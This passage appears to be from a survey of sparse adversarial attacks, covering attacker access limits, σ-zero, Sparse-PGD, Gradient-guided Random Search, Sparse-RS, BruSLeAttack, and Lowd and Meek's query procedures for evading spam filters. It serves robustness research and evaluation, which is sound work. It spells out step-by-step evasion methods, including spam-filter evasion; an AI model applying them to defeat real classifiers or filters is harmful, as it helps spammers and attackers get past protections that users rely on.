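An attacker with a limit has to account for it during the search. Shirian and colleagues tried clipping an attack's changes to the limit only after the attack had finished. One attack on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded on only 3.8% of images this way, compared with 91.9% when it stayed within the limit throughout.

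The linear example shows why. Suppose the attacker computes the dense attack and then keeps only its changes to the heavy and medium inputs. Those inputs move by 0.171 each, which lowers the score by about 1.03, but the attacker needs to lower it by 2.4. An attacker who plans from the start to change only those two inputs moves each by 0.5 and lowers the score by 3.

*FENCE* (2019), a study of attacks on security classifiers, found a similar gap. An ordinary L2 attack changed almost every feature, while two attacks that followed the rules of the data changed four on average. Another attack, which corrected the features to fit those rules only after changing them, succeeded on 2 of 412 examples.

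### Which inputs the attacker can write and read

A sparse attack usually assumes that the attacker can choose any k inputs. Many attackers have less choice. Their access can be described with two sets: the writable set W, which contains the inputs they can change, and the readable set R, which contains the inputs they can observe. The writable set adds a constraint to the attack problem:

δᵢ = 0 for every input i outside W

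The readable set limits the information available to the attacker, so δ can depend only on the values of inputs in R.

In the linear example, an attacker who can't write the heavy input must change four inputs instead of two: the medium one and three light ones. If the attacker can't write the medium input either, the attack takes five light ones. If the attacker can write only four light inputs, the score can fall by at most 2, so no attack exists.

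Some inputs can be changed in only one direction. For example, attackers could only increase the keyword counts in Biggio and colleagues' PDF files. Suppose the heavy and medium inputs in the example have positive weights and the light ones have negative weights. An attacker who can only increase inputs gains nothing by changing the heavy and medium ones, because raising them would raise the score. This attacker also needs five light inputs.

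In all these cases, the best sparse attack on a linear classifier still changes the inputs with the largest values of |wᵢ|rᵢ, where wᵢ is the input's weight and rᵢ is how far it can move in the direction that helps the attacker. For an input that the attacker can't change, or can move only in the wrong direction, rᵢ is zero. An input that is too expensive to change can be treated the same way. *FENCE* gives the example of a feature that an attacker could change only by registering a malicious domain, and suggests treating it as unchangeable if that costs too much.

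### Chosen and imposed inputs

An attacker who can choose which k inputs to change is stronger than one who must use a given set. A burglar might pick the two most useful sensors in a building, while an intruder in a water-treatment plant might control only the sensors connected to one hacked device.

The linear example has 45 possible pairs of inputs, and only the nine that include the heavy input can bring the score below zero. An attacker who chooses the pair always succeeds, but one who receives a random pair succeeds one time in five. Robust accuracy against the best choice of k inputs is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy for any imposed set of k inputs, but it may be far below the actual figure for a particular set.

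However, an imposed set of inputs makes the best attack easier to compute, because the attacker only has to search for the right values, not the right combination of inputs. The allowed perturbations again form a convex set, so a gradient attack can change the writable inputs and leave the others alone. The search may still miss the best values if the model is complicated enough.

An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights but can read only some of its inputs can still push each writable input in the best direction, because that direction depends only on the sign of the input's weight. But they can't tell whether they have pushed far enough to change the classification. On a non-linear model, the best direction may depend on the inputs they can't see.

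### How limited access affected one attack

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) includes both sets in its FAIL model of attackers, named for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Features are the inputs the attacker knows about, algorithms cover knowledge of how the victim's model works, instances are the training examples the attacker has, and leverage is the writable set, the inputs the attacker can change.

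They warn that inputs the attacker can't change may cancel the effect of the ones they can, and that changing one input may alter others. Their examples include a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws hackers will exploit. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases. Tweets posted to change how often certain words appear also increase the total number of tweets, which is another input to the system.

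Suciu and colleagues tested leverage on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They used JSMA, an attack that selects pixels in pairs, and discarded any changes it made near the edge of the image. Each row of the table covers 100 attacks.

| Share of the image the attacker could write | Success against the victim's model |
|---|---|
| 18% | 4% |
| 41% | 34% |
| 62% | 80% |
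| 100% | 80% |

Losing access to the outer 38% of the image made no difference, probably because MNIST digits sit in the middle and leave the margins blank. The success rate at 18% was low, but an attack designed for the smaller area might have done much better. In all three restricted tests, the attack appeared to succeed 80% of the time on the attacker's own model, which suggests that it computed its changes as if it could alter the whole image.

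In separate tests, the attacker could read only part of each image and trained a substitute model on images with a border three or six pixels wide cropped off. The attack then succeeded against the victim's model at most 7% of the time. The missing pixels were only part of the reason, because an attacker who saw whole images and trained a substitute model on 70% of the victim's training data still succeeded only 18% of the time.

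### Why a few inputs may be enough

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks should be vulnerable to changes in very few inputs, and that how many must change depends mainly on the number of classes and not on the size of the input.

The analysis starts with a simpler model, in which flat boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Each region corresponds to a different combination of sides of the boundaries, so 20 boundaries can create over a million regions. The attacker wants to move an input from one region to another.

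Changing a single input moves the point relative to all 20 boundaries. If it pushes the point towards the correct side of every boundary, a large enough change will reach the target region. With random boundaries, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns of sides, so the attacker would need about a million inputs for one of them to be likely to have the right pattern.

Changing two inputs gives the attacker many more options. The attacker can produce 40 different patterns from a single pair by varying how much each input changes. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n inputs, so about 250 inputs provide more pair-and-pattern combinations than there are patterns. Many combinations produce the same pattern, and in Shamir and colleagues' test with 250 inputs, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

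The argument for neural networks uses the fact that many networks are piecewise linear: they behave like a linear function within each of many small regions. A network with m classes produces m scores. If the attacker can adjust m inputs, then within one region there are m equations and m unknowns, which usually have a solution. Shamir and colleagues use this to change an image x until its scores match those of an image y from the target class:

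1. Draw a straight line from x to y and record how the scores change along it.
2. Choose m inputs to adjust, and keep all the others at their values in x.
3. Solve the equations for the change in those m inputs that moves the scores along the recorded path.
4. Continue until the network enters a new linear region, then solve the new equations.
5. Repeat until the scores equal those of y.

The L0 count stays at m because each changed input counts once, however many times the attack changes it. This argument would not work for L2, where many small changes can add up to a large distance.

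The method can get stuck at the border between two regions if the equations on each side send it back to the other. One more adjustable input lets the attacker get past the border, so Shamir and colleagues expect about m + 1 changes to be enough for a network with m classes. They tested this on a small MNIST network with ten classes. Their method failed with ten pixels, but with eleven it turned an image of a 7 into any other digit, using the same eleven of the 784 pixels each time. Many runs failed to reach the target, so they ran the method up to 1,000 times and kept the best result.

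The method matches all ten scores of another image, which is more than most attackers need. An attacker who just wants a wrong answer only has to bring the margin below zero. Fewer than m changes may be enough for that, so m + 1 is not a minimum.

The argument's main weakness is that it lets inputs take any value. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. The assumption matters even in the linear example. Without range limits, an attacker could evade the detector by moving any one of the light inputs by 2.4. If each can move by only 0.5, the attacker has to change five of them.

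It also affects whether the choice of inputs matters. The method starts with an arbitrary set, so an imposed set of m + 1 inputs would be about as useful as a chosen one. In their experiment, however, Shamir and colleagues picked the eleven pixels that varied most across the training images. In Suciu and colleagues' most restricted test, the attacker could change about 140 pixels and still succeeded only 4% of the time, although the attack was not designed for the restriction.

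Shamir and colleagues conclude that training on attacked examples should not remove these weaknesses, because the network stays piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. That conclusion also assumes that input values can have an unlimited range. Within a fixed range, training could still increase the number of inputs an attacker has to change. Shamir and colleagues leave the effect of range limits open, and suggest that an attacker could make up for smaller changes by changing more inputs.

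## White-box sparse attacks on image classifiers

In a white-box sparse attack, the attacker has to decide which few pixels to change and which colours to give them. The gradient can guide both decisions, but it describes only the effect of small changes, and a sparse attack makes large changes to individual pixels. Sparse attacks differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Early attacks

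The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Suciu and colleagues ran on handwritten digits, selects pixels greedily. It uses the gradients of the class scores to find the pixels that most influence the model's prediction, changes them, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with an L2 attack that may change every pixel. It estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to that pixel. It then restores the pixels that contribute least and reruns the L2 attack on the rest, repeating until too few pixels remain for the attack to succeed.

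SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and looks for a perturbation with a small L1 norm that crosses it. The perturbation usually changes few pixels, but the attack sets no limit on the number. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that the attack becomes far weaker if its perturbations are cut down to a fixed number of pixels.

PGD0 is projected gradient descent under an L0 limit, which caps the number of pixels it can change. *SegPAR* (2026) notes that it tends to get stuck with a poor choice of pixels.

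Carlini and Wagner's attack, SparseFool and PGD0 all find a dense change and then make it sparse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* argues that they therefore use gradients to judge full pixel changes, where gradients are least reliable.

### σ-zero: shrinking a successful attack

Cinà and colleagues designed σ-zero to find the smallest number of inputs that an attacker must change. The L0 count itself gives a gradient search nothing to follow, because it stays the same until a change reaches exactly zero. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

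smooth count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged input adds 0 to this count, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The total is close to the true number of changed inputs when every change is either large or zero.

The attack minimises the smooth count, divided by the number of inputs, plus a loss. The loss falls with the margin while the model is right and is zero once the model is wrong. The search therefore works mainly on causing a mistake until it has one, and then on reducing the number of changes. If it removes too many and the model recovers, the loss returns and the search goes back to causing a mistake. Each step works as follows:

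1. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that the steepest slope is 1.
2. Move every input in the direction that lowers the total, and clip it to its valid range.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the model is now wrong, or lower it slightly if the model is still right.
5. Save the perturbation if it is the smallest successful one so far, then reduce the step size and repeat.

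The threshold determines which inputs change, and the gradient steps set their values. The first step moves the input with the steepest slope by up to 1, so any input whose slope is less than 30% as steep immediately returns to its original value.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On one CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values. Without the threshold, the median was 3,070, because the smooth count leaves many tiny changes in place. Keeping the threshold fixed instead of adjusting it during the attack also gave a median of 32. Without gradient rescaling, the median rose to 65.

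The minimum-change attack that came closest to σ-zero starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. On one model for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it changed a median of 14 colour values, compared with 13 for σ-zero. It took 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero took less than three.

### Sparse-PGD: a mask and a set of colours

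Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, works with a fixed budget of k pixels. It keeps the choice of pixels separate from the choice of colours by writing the perturbation as a product:

δ = p × m

Here p contains a colour change for every pixel in the image, and m is a mask that equals 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 for the rest. A mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, so the attack keeps a running score for each pixel and gives the mask to the k highest scores. At each step, it does the following:

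1. Move the colour changes in p by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does under an L∞ limit, and clip them to the valid range.
2. Adjust the pixels' scores with a gradient step.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the k highest scores.
4. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps and the model is still right, replace the scores with random ones.

A pixel outside the mask keeps its score from one step to the next, so over many steps it can overtake a pixel inside the mask and replace it. PGD0 makes such replacements difficult.

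The attack comes in two versions. The projected version updates only the colours of pixels in the mask, because the others have no effect on the current image. The unprojected version updates all the colours, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a useful colour. Zhong and Liu found that the projected version is better at improving a given choice of pixels, while the unprojected version is better at exploring new choices.

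### How a weak attack overstates robustness

Because neither version is best on every model, Zhong and Liu combined them in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version, then the projected version, and finally Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the model's scores. Each attack gets 10,000 steps per image. The ensemble counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds, and runs the later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

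Testing with a single attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu trained one CIFAR-10 model on images altered by PGD0. Its robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 56.0% against PGD0 but 2.4% against the ensemble. The model had learned to resist PGD0, but the ensemble still succeeded on almost all the images where PGD0 failed.

Sparse-PGD has the same weakness. Zhong and Liu trained another model against Sparse-PGD, and its robust accuracy was 75.9% and 75.3% under the two versions of the attack. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, reduced this to 36.2%. More than half of the model's apparent robustness under Sparse-PGD was therefore due to the attack missing adversarial examples that exist.

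Researchers call this gradient masking. The model still makes mistakes on nearby inputs, but its gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. The usual remedy is to add a gradient-free attack, but it can't replace the gradient-based ones. On a model trained against L1 attacks, robust accuracy was 25.0% under the gradient-free Sparse-RS and 17.9% under the projected version of Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients.

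### Sparse attacks as local search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines whether one attack can replace all three. It describes every sparse attack as a local search over a set of pixels and their colours. At each step, the attack proposes a change to its current attempt and uses a rule to accept or reject that change.

Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose each change to the image and keeps the change even if it makes the result worse. Sparse-RS tries random pixels and colours and keeps a change only if it lowers its loss. The ensemble needs both attacks because Sparse-PGD relies too much on the gradient and Sparse-RS doesn't use it.

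A simplified example shows the value of rejecting bad proposals. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker, and an attack that changes 20 pixels succeeds if at least ten of them are helpful. If the gradient gives no information and the attack accepts every proposal, each set it tries has at most about a one-in-70-million chance of success.

Now suppose that the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. Starting with no helpful pixels, it finds the first after about 20 swaps on average, since 50 of the 1,004 pixels outside the set are helpful. Progress slows as fewer remain, and the tenth takes about 45 swaps. The whole search takes about 300. (The example assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, whatever the others are.)

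### Why slopes mislead for a full pixel change

An attacker can predict the effect of changing a pixel by multiplying the change in each colour value by that value's slope and adding the results. This assumes that the slopes stay the same as the colour values change.

Suppose a pixel in a greyscale image is black and the margin's slope with respect to it is −0.5. A linear estimate predicts that turning the pixel white, a change of 1, will lower the margin by 0.5. But if the slope rises steadily from −0.5 to 0.7 as the pixel brightens, its average is 0.1, and the margin rises by 0.1 instead. The estimate is almost exact for a change of 0.01, which lowers the margin by 0.00494 rather than the predicted 0.005. Dense attacks take many small steps like this and recompute the slopes after each one.

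The general bound on the error uses two numbers. C is the number of colour values per pixel, normally three, and λ is the most by which the pixel's slopes can change per unit of distance that its colour moves. The bound is:

|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC / 2

To derive the bound, let D be the distance the colour moves. After a fraction t of the move, the slopes have changed by at most λtD. Multiplying by D and averaging over the move gives an error of at most λD²/2. No colour value can move by more than 1, so D² is at most C. In the grey example, C is 1 and λ is 1.2, so the bound is 0.6, which equals the actual error.

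The gradient alone is enough to guarantee that changing the pixel will help if the predicted fall in the margin is larger than the bound, but not if it is smaller. Since λ is hard to know for a real network, the study instead stopped searches partway through and compared the predicted effect of changing each pixel with the true effect.

### Five rules for using the gradient

The measurements led to five rules, which together define an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS).

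**An attack should accept a change only if it lowers the true margin**, because the predicted effect of a change can be a poor guide to its true effect. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet. It was negative on the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, which helps to explain why Sparse-PGD did so badly on them.

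**Follow the ranking of new pixels loosely.** GRS ranks the pixels outside its set by how much each should lower the margin if given its best colour. This is the neural-network version of |wᵢ|rᵢ, the slope times the room to move, added up over the pixel's colour values. The attack then draws pixels at random with these odds:

chance of choosing a pixel ∝ exp(z / T)

The score z is the pixel's predicted benefit in standard deviations above the average, and the temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. GRS sets T to 4, which makes a pixel three standard deviations above average about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one. With T set to 1, it would be 20 times as likely.

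The highest-ranked pixels can be bad choices. On two ImageNet models trained against L∞ attacks, changing the top 0.1% of pixels was expected to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the steepest slopes were also the ones whose slopes changed the most.

To make room for new pixels, GRS drops those that seem to contribute least to the attack. On the four ImageNet models trained against L∞ attacks, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping pixels, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them. GRS therefore uses a temperature of 1 when dropping pixels, so that it follows the ranking more closely than when adding them.

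GRS uses the sign of the margin's slope to set each of a new pixel's colour values to whichever end of its range should lower the margin. With three colour values, there are eight such extreme colours, so a random choice among them would be the best one 12.5% of the time. The colour GRS chose was the best one 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet. GRS doesn't adjust the colour afterwards, because spending those steps on swapping pixels was just as effective in tests.

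The attack keeps a list of the pixels it has tried and doesn't propose them again until it accepts a change. It clears the list after each accepted change. Without the list, it would keep proposing the same few pixels, because the gradient stays the same after a rejected proposal.

Put together, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose k random pixels and give them random colours. Compute the margin and the gradient.
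2. Decide how many pixels to swap. The number starts at 80% of k and falls in stages to one.
3. Draw that many pixels to add and to drop, leaving out those on the list.
4. Give the new pixels the colours indicated by their slopes.
5. Compute the new margin and gradient. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes a mistake or the steps run out.

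### How GRS compares with the ensemble

The study tested GRS on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models, with 10,000 steps for each attack. The pixel budgets were five and ten for the one CIFAR-10 model with ordinary training and 20 for the other 11, giving 13 configurations. The ImageNet budgets were 20, 50 and 100 pixels out of 50,176. The images used to choose the attack's settings were separate from the test images.

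The table shows robust accuracy for some of these tests, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better result from its two versions.

| Model and budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks, 20 pixels | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% |
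| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, convolutional network trained against L∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against L∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

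The main comparison covered the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and the five ImageNet models at 50 pixels. In 17 of these 18 settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in the ensemble and at most one percentage point weaker than the full ensemble. It beat the ensemble by a statistically significant margin in eight settings.

GRS also needed less computation than the full ensemble. If running the model once takes one unit of computation and computing a gradient takes two more, each step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three units and each step of Sparse-RS takes one. The full ensemble can therefore use seven units for every three that GRS uses. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as running all three attacks in full.

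The ensemble still did better in some cases. On the L2-trained model in the table, it broke 50 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. An earlier version of GRS also did worse than the ensemble on this model, even with about as much computation. On the ordinary ImageNet model, the ensemble did better at 100 pixels, where it reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% against 0.9% for GRS, and at 50 pixels for one of the three random starting points tested.

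Using GRS and the ensemble together gives a better estimate of robust accuracy than using either alone. The combination lowered robust accuracy to 3.9% on the L2-trained model and to 23.4% on the ImageNet transformer.

### What makes GRS effective

The study changed one part of the attack at a time to find out which rules mattered. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to robust accuracy. The last two rows come from an earlier version of GRS that performed equally well on CIFAR-10.

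| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every proposal | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| Allow repeated proposals | up to 4.0 | up to 2.0 |
| Give new pixels random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 | – |
| Choose pixels to add and drop uniformly at random | 0.5 to 1.3 | – |

Accepting every proposal weakened the attack by far the most. The largest increase, from 58.0% to 87.2%, was on a model trained against Sparse-PGD. Since GRS also uses gradients, this suggests that Sparse-PGD fails on such models largely because it accepts bad steps, not simply because it uses misleading gradients.

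Sparse-RS already rejects bad proposals, so GRS's advantage over it must come from the other rules. When the earlier version of GRS used random proposals like those in Sparse-RS, robust accuracy on the L2-trained model rose from 6.3% to 12.2%.

On the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, ranking individual pixels by gradient was worse than chance, and choosing their colours by gradient was no better than chance. Yet for reasons that remain unexplained, GRS was as strong as Sparse-RS on one of these models and 3.4 points stronger on the other, where choosing pixels and colours by gradient still helped.

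### Why minimum-change attacks can look weak

σ-zero looks weak in the comparison with GRS. On the nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, it left a robust accuracy of 19% to 37% at 20 pixels, while the ensemble left 5% to 14%. But Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero beat PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations.

Part of the explanation is that σ-zero counts colour values, while the GRS study set its budget in pixels. An attack that changes one colour value in each of 24 pixels changes 24 values, while one that changes all three values in each of 15 pixels changes 45. σ-zero would select the first attack, even though it exceeds a 20-pixel budget and the second does not.

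Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) show this trade-off in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. They built one version of their attack to change as few colour values as possible and another to change as few pixels as possible. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the first changed 14 values across 10 pixels, and the second changed 18 values across 6 pixels.

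A minimum-change attack also runs without a set budget. If σ-zero's best result changes 21 pixels, it counts as a failure at a budget of 20. A fixed-budget attack can use all 20 pixels from the start and doesn't have to search for a smaller solution.

Cinà and colleagues also used fewer steps than the GRS study. In their main comparison, they gave σ-zero and Sparse-PGD 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000, while the GRS study gave each attack 10,000. Sparse-RS in particular needs many steps to do well.

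On ImageNet, σ-zero's results were much closer to those of the other attacks, even when the budget was counted in pixels. It slightly outperformed the ensemble on the convolutional network in the table and did not differ significantly from GRS on two of the five models.

### Attacks on groups of pixels

A pixel is a group of three colour values, and the same idea extends to larger groups, such as rows or square patches. A group-sparse attack limits the number of groups that contain any change, much like a cost function that counts access to a whole group of inputs once. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) adds this number to the loss and also caps the size of each change. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) uses a norm that encourages changes to concentrate in a few groups, but this doesn't guarantee that few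 pixels change. When Heshmati and colleagues tested this attack on an ImageNet network, it changed over 17,000 pixels and fooled the model on only 65.5% of images. Their own attack uses a smooth count of overlapping square windows, and it succeeded on every image with an average of 666 changed pixels. Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD by letting the mask choose groups instead of single pixels. One of their CIFAR-10 models, trained against scattered changes, had a robust accuracy of 61.7% when the attacker could change any 20 pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker could change one 5 × 5 patch, which contains five more pixels but gives the attacker far less choice about where they go.

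## Sparse attacks that can only query the model

An attacker who can only query the model must limit queries as well as changed inputs, because each query takes time, may cost money and may attract attention. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes both limits in its definition of a query-only attack, so an attack fails if it runs out of queries before it finds a small enough perturbation that works. Attackers can often use fewer queries if they change more inputs.

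### Finding a cheap evasion by trial and error

Lowd and Meek studied how close an attacker can get to the minimal evasion cost when a filter answers only "spam" or "not spam". The attacker knows the cost of each change and starts with two messages, one the filter flags and one it lets through. Lowd and Meek count the problem as solvable if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and with the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two messages. In a looser version, the attacker only needs a message that costs at most k times the minimum.

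Some filters make even this impossible. Suppose a filter lets through only two of all possible messages, and the attacker already has the one with the higher cost. Querying any other message except the lower-cost one returns "spam", so the attacker can find that message only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

Linear classifiers with continuous inputs are much easier to attack:

1. Start with the flagged message and change its inputs one at a time to match the message that passes. At some point the answer flips, and the input that flipped it must have a non-zero weight. Call it input A.
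2. Adjust A by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the boundary, then move A one unit further in the direction that passes.
3. From that point, change each of the other inputs on its own until the filter flags the message again. An input that needs a change of 0.5 has twice the weight of A, and one that needs a change of 4 has a quarter of it.
4. Find the input with the most weight per unit of cost. Change it in the original message until the filter lets the message through.

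The last step works because, when costs are linear, the minimum-cost attack on a linear classifier changes a single input. Each halving doubles the precision of a measurement, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like with relatively few extra queries.

### On/off inputs

An attacker can't measure a weight this way if the input is either on or off, like the presence of a word. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether an input can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

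For example, suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and the filter flags any message whose total is above 8. The fourth word matters, because a message with the first two words scores exactly 8 and adding the fourth gets it flagged. If the threshold were 10, the fourth word would never matter, because no combination of the other three adds up to 10. With thousands of words, checking for such a combination can take impossibly long.

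Fortunately for the attacker, a cheap evasion doesn't require this knowledge. If every change costs one unit, a simple procedure finds a message that costs at most twice the minimum. It starts with the message that passes and treats each difference from the spam message as a change:

1. Undo any change that the message doesn't need in order to pass.
2. Replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes.
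3. Repeat until neither step helps.

To see why this works, suppose the procedure stops at nine changes when a different set of four would be enough. Let G be the amount by which the score has to fall. The message needs all nine changes, so any eight of them lower the score by less than G. Divide those eight into four pairs, and at least one pair must lower the score by less than G/4. But the best change in the set of four lowers it by at least G/4, so the procedure could have replaced that pair and would not have stopped. (Lowd and Meek's full proof also covers sets that have some changes in common.)

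### How many test messages a spammer needs

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this procedure on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 on/off features. The simulated spammer sent test messages to an account behind the filter, and could add or disguise words from one of three lists at a cost of one unit per word. The table shows medians from 1,000 runs for each combination, leaving out runs that failed at the start.

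| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
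| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, well within the theoretical limit of two. A shorter word list reduced the number of queries by more than 90%, but the spammer then had to change more words. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its words had large weights.

The spammer failed to find any word that flipped the answer in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually solve this by starting with a different pair of messages. Even 9,000 test emails is a lot to disguise one message, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. But Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse, and say that a spammer who knew more about email could use far fewer queries.

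### The one-pixel attack

Query-only attacks on images have to search over colours as well as pixels. The one-pixel attack, which Su and colleagues published in 2019, keeps this search small by changing only one pixel. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers: the pixel's row, its column and its three colour values.

The attack searches with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates. It creates a new candidate by scaling the difference between two existing ones and adding the result to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it works better, judging by the model's scores.

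This approach doesn't extend well to more pixels. Changing twenty pixels would mean searching over 100 numbers, and *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) notes that the one-pixel limit was a way to avoid such a high-dimensional search. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) adds that the one-pixel attack needs many queries and has a fairly low success rate on large networks and high-resolution images.

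### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, use a simpler search that can handle many pixels:

1. Choose k random pixels and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Swap some of these pixels for random new ones with random extreme colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the attack goes on.

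Croce and colleagues explain why random swaps can save queries by analysing a linear model with d on/off inputs. Measuring every weight would take about d queries. But suppose the attacker doesn't need the best k inputs, and any k from the best m will do. If i of the chosen inputs are already among the best m, a random swap removes a bad input with probability (k − i)/k and adds a good one with probability (m − i)/(d − k). The expected wait for a swap that does both is one divided by the product of these probabilities. Adding up the waits gives:

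expected queries = Σ (d − k)k / ((k − i)(m − i)), for i from 0 to k − 1

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. If they were on/off inputs to a linear model, an attacker would need fewer than 9,000 queries on average to find 50 of the best 5,000, and several times as many to find 50 of the best 1,000.

On ImageNet networks, Croce and colleagues allowed attacks to change 50 pixels and make up to 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 to 4.2%, while a version of PGD0 that estimated gradients from queries reduced it only to 48.2%. Sparse-RS also beat the white-box version of PGD0, which reduced accuracy to 18.8%, although newer white-box attacks such as Gradient-guided Random Search are much stronger than PGD0.

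A larger pixel budget can greatly reduce the number of queries the attack needs. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network on every image it tried, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

### Learning from earlier queries

Sparse-RS doesn't record which pixels were useful in earlier swaps. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), which also uses the model's scores, records how often removing each pixel made the attack worse and tends to keep the pixels that seem to matter most.

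BruSLeAttack generates one image of random extreme colours at the start, and every changed pixel takes its colour from the same position in that image. The attack then only has to choose which pixels to change, and it favours those where the new colour differs most from the original.

The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 network still classified correctly after an attack with 5,000 queries. The network had classified all of them correctly beforehand.

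| Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| 40 | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| 60 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 80 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.0% |

BruSLeAttack's advantage over Sparse-RS was much smaller on a network trained against L2 attacks. When the attacks could change 100 pixels, that network classified 66.4% of the images correctly under BruSLeAttack and 68.4% under Sparse-RS.

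Vo and colleagues also found that a vision transformer was harder to fool than the ResNets in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. BruSLeAttack needed 10,000 queries to lower the transformer's accuracy to the level that the ResNets reached after only 4,000. Vo and colleagues suggest that a few changed pixels have less influence on a transformer because it combines information from the whole image.

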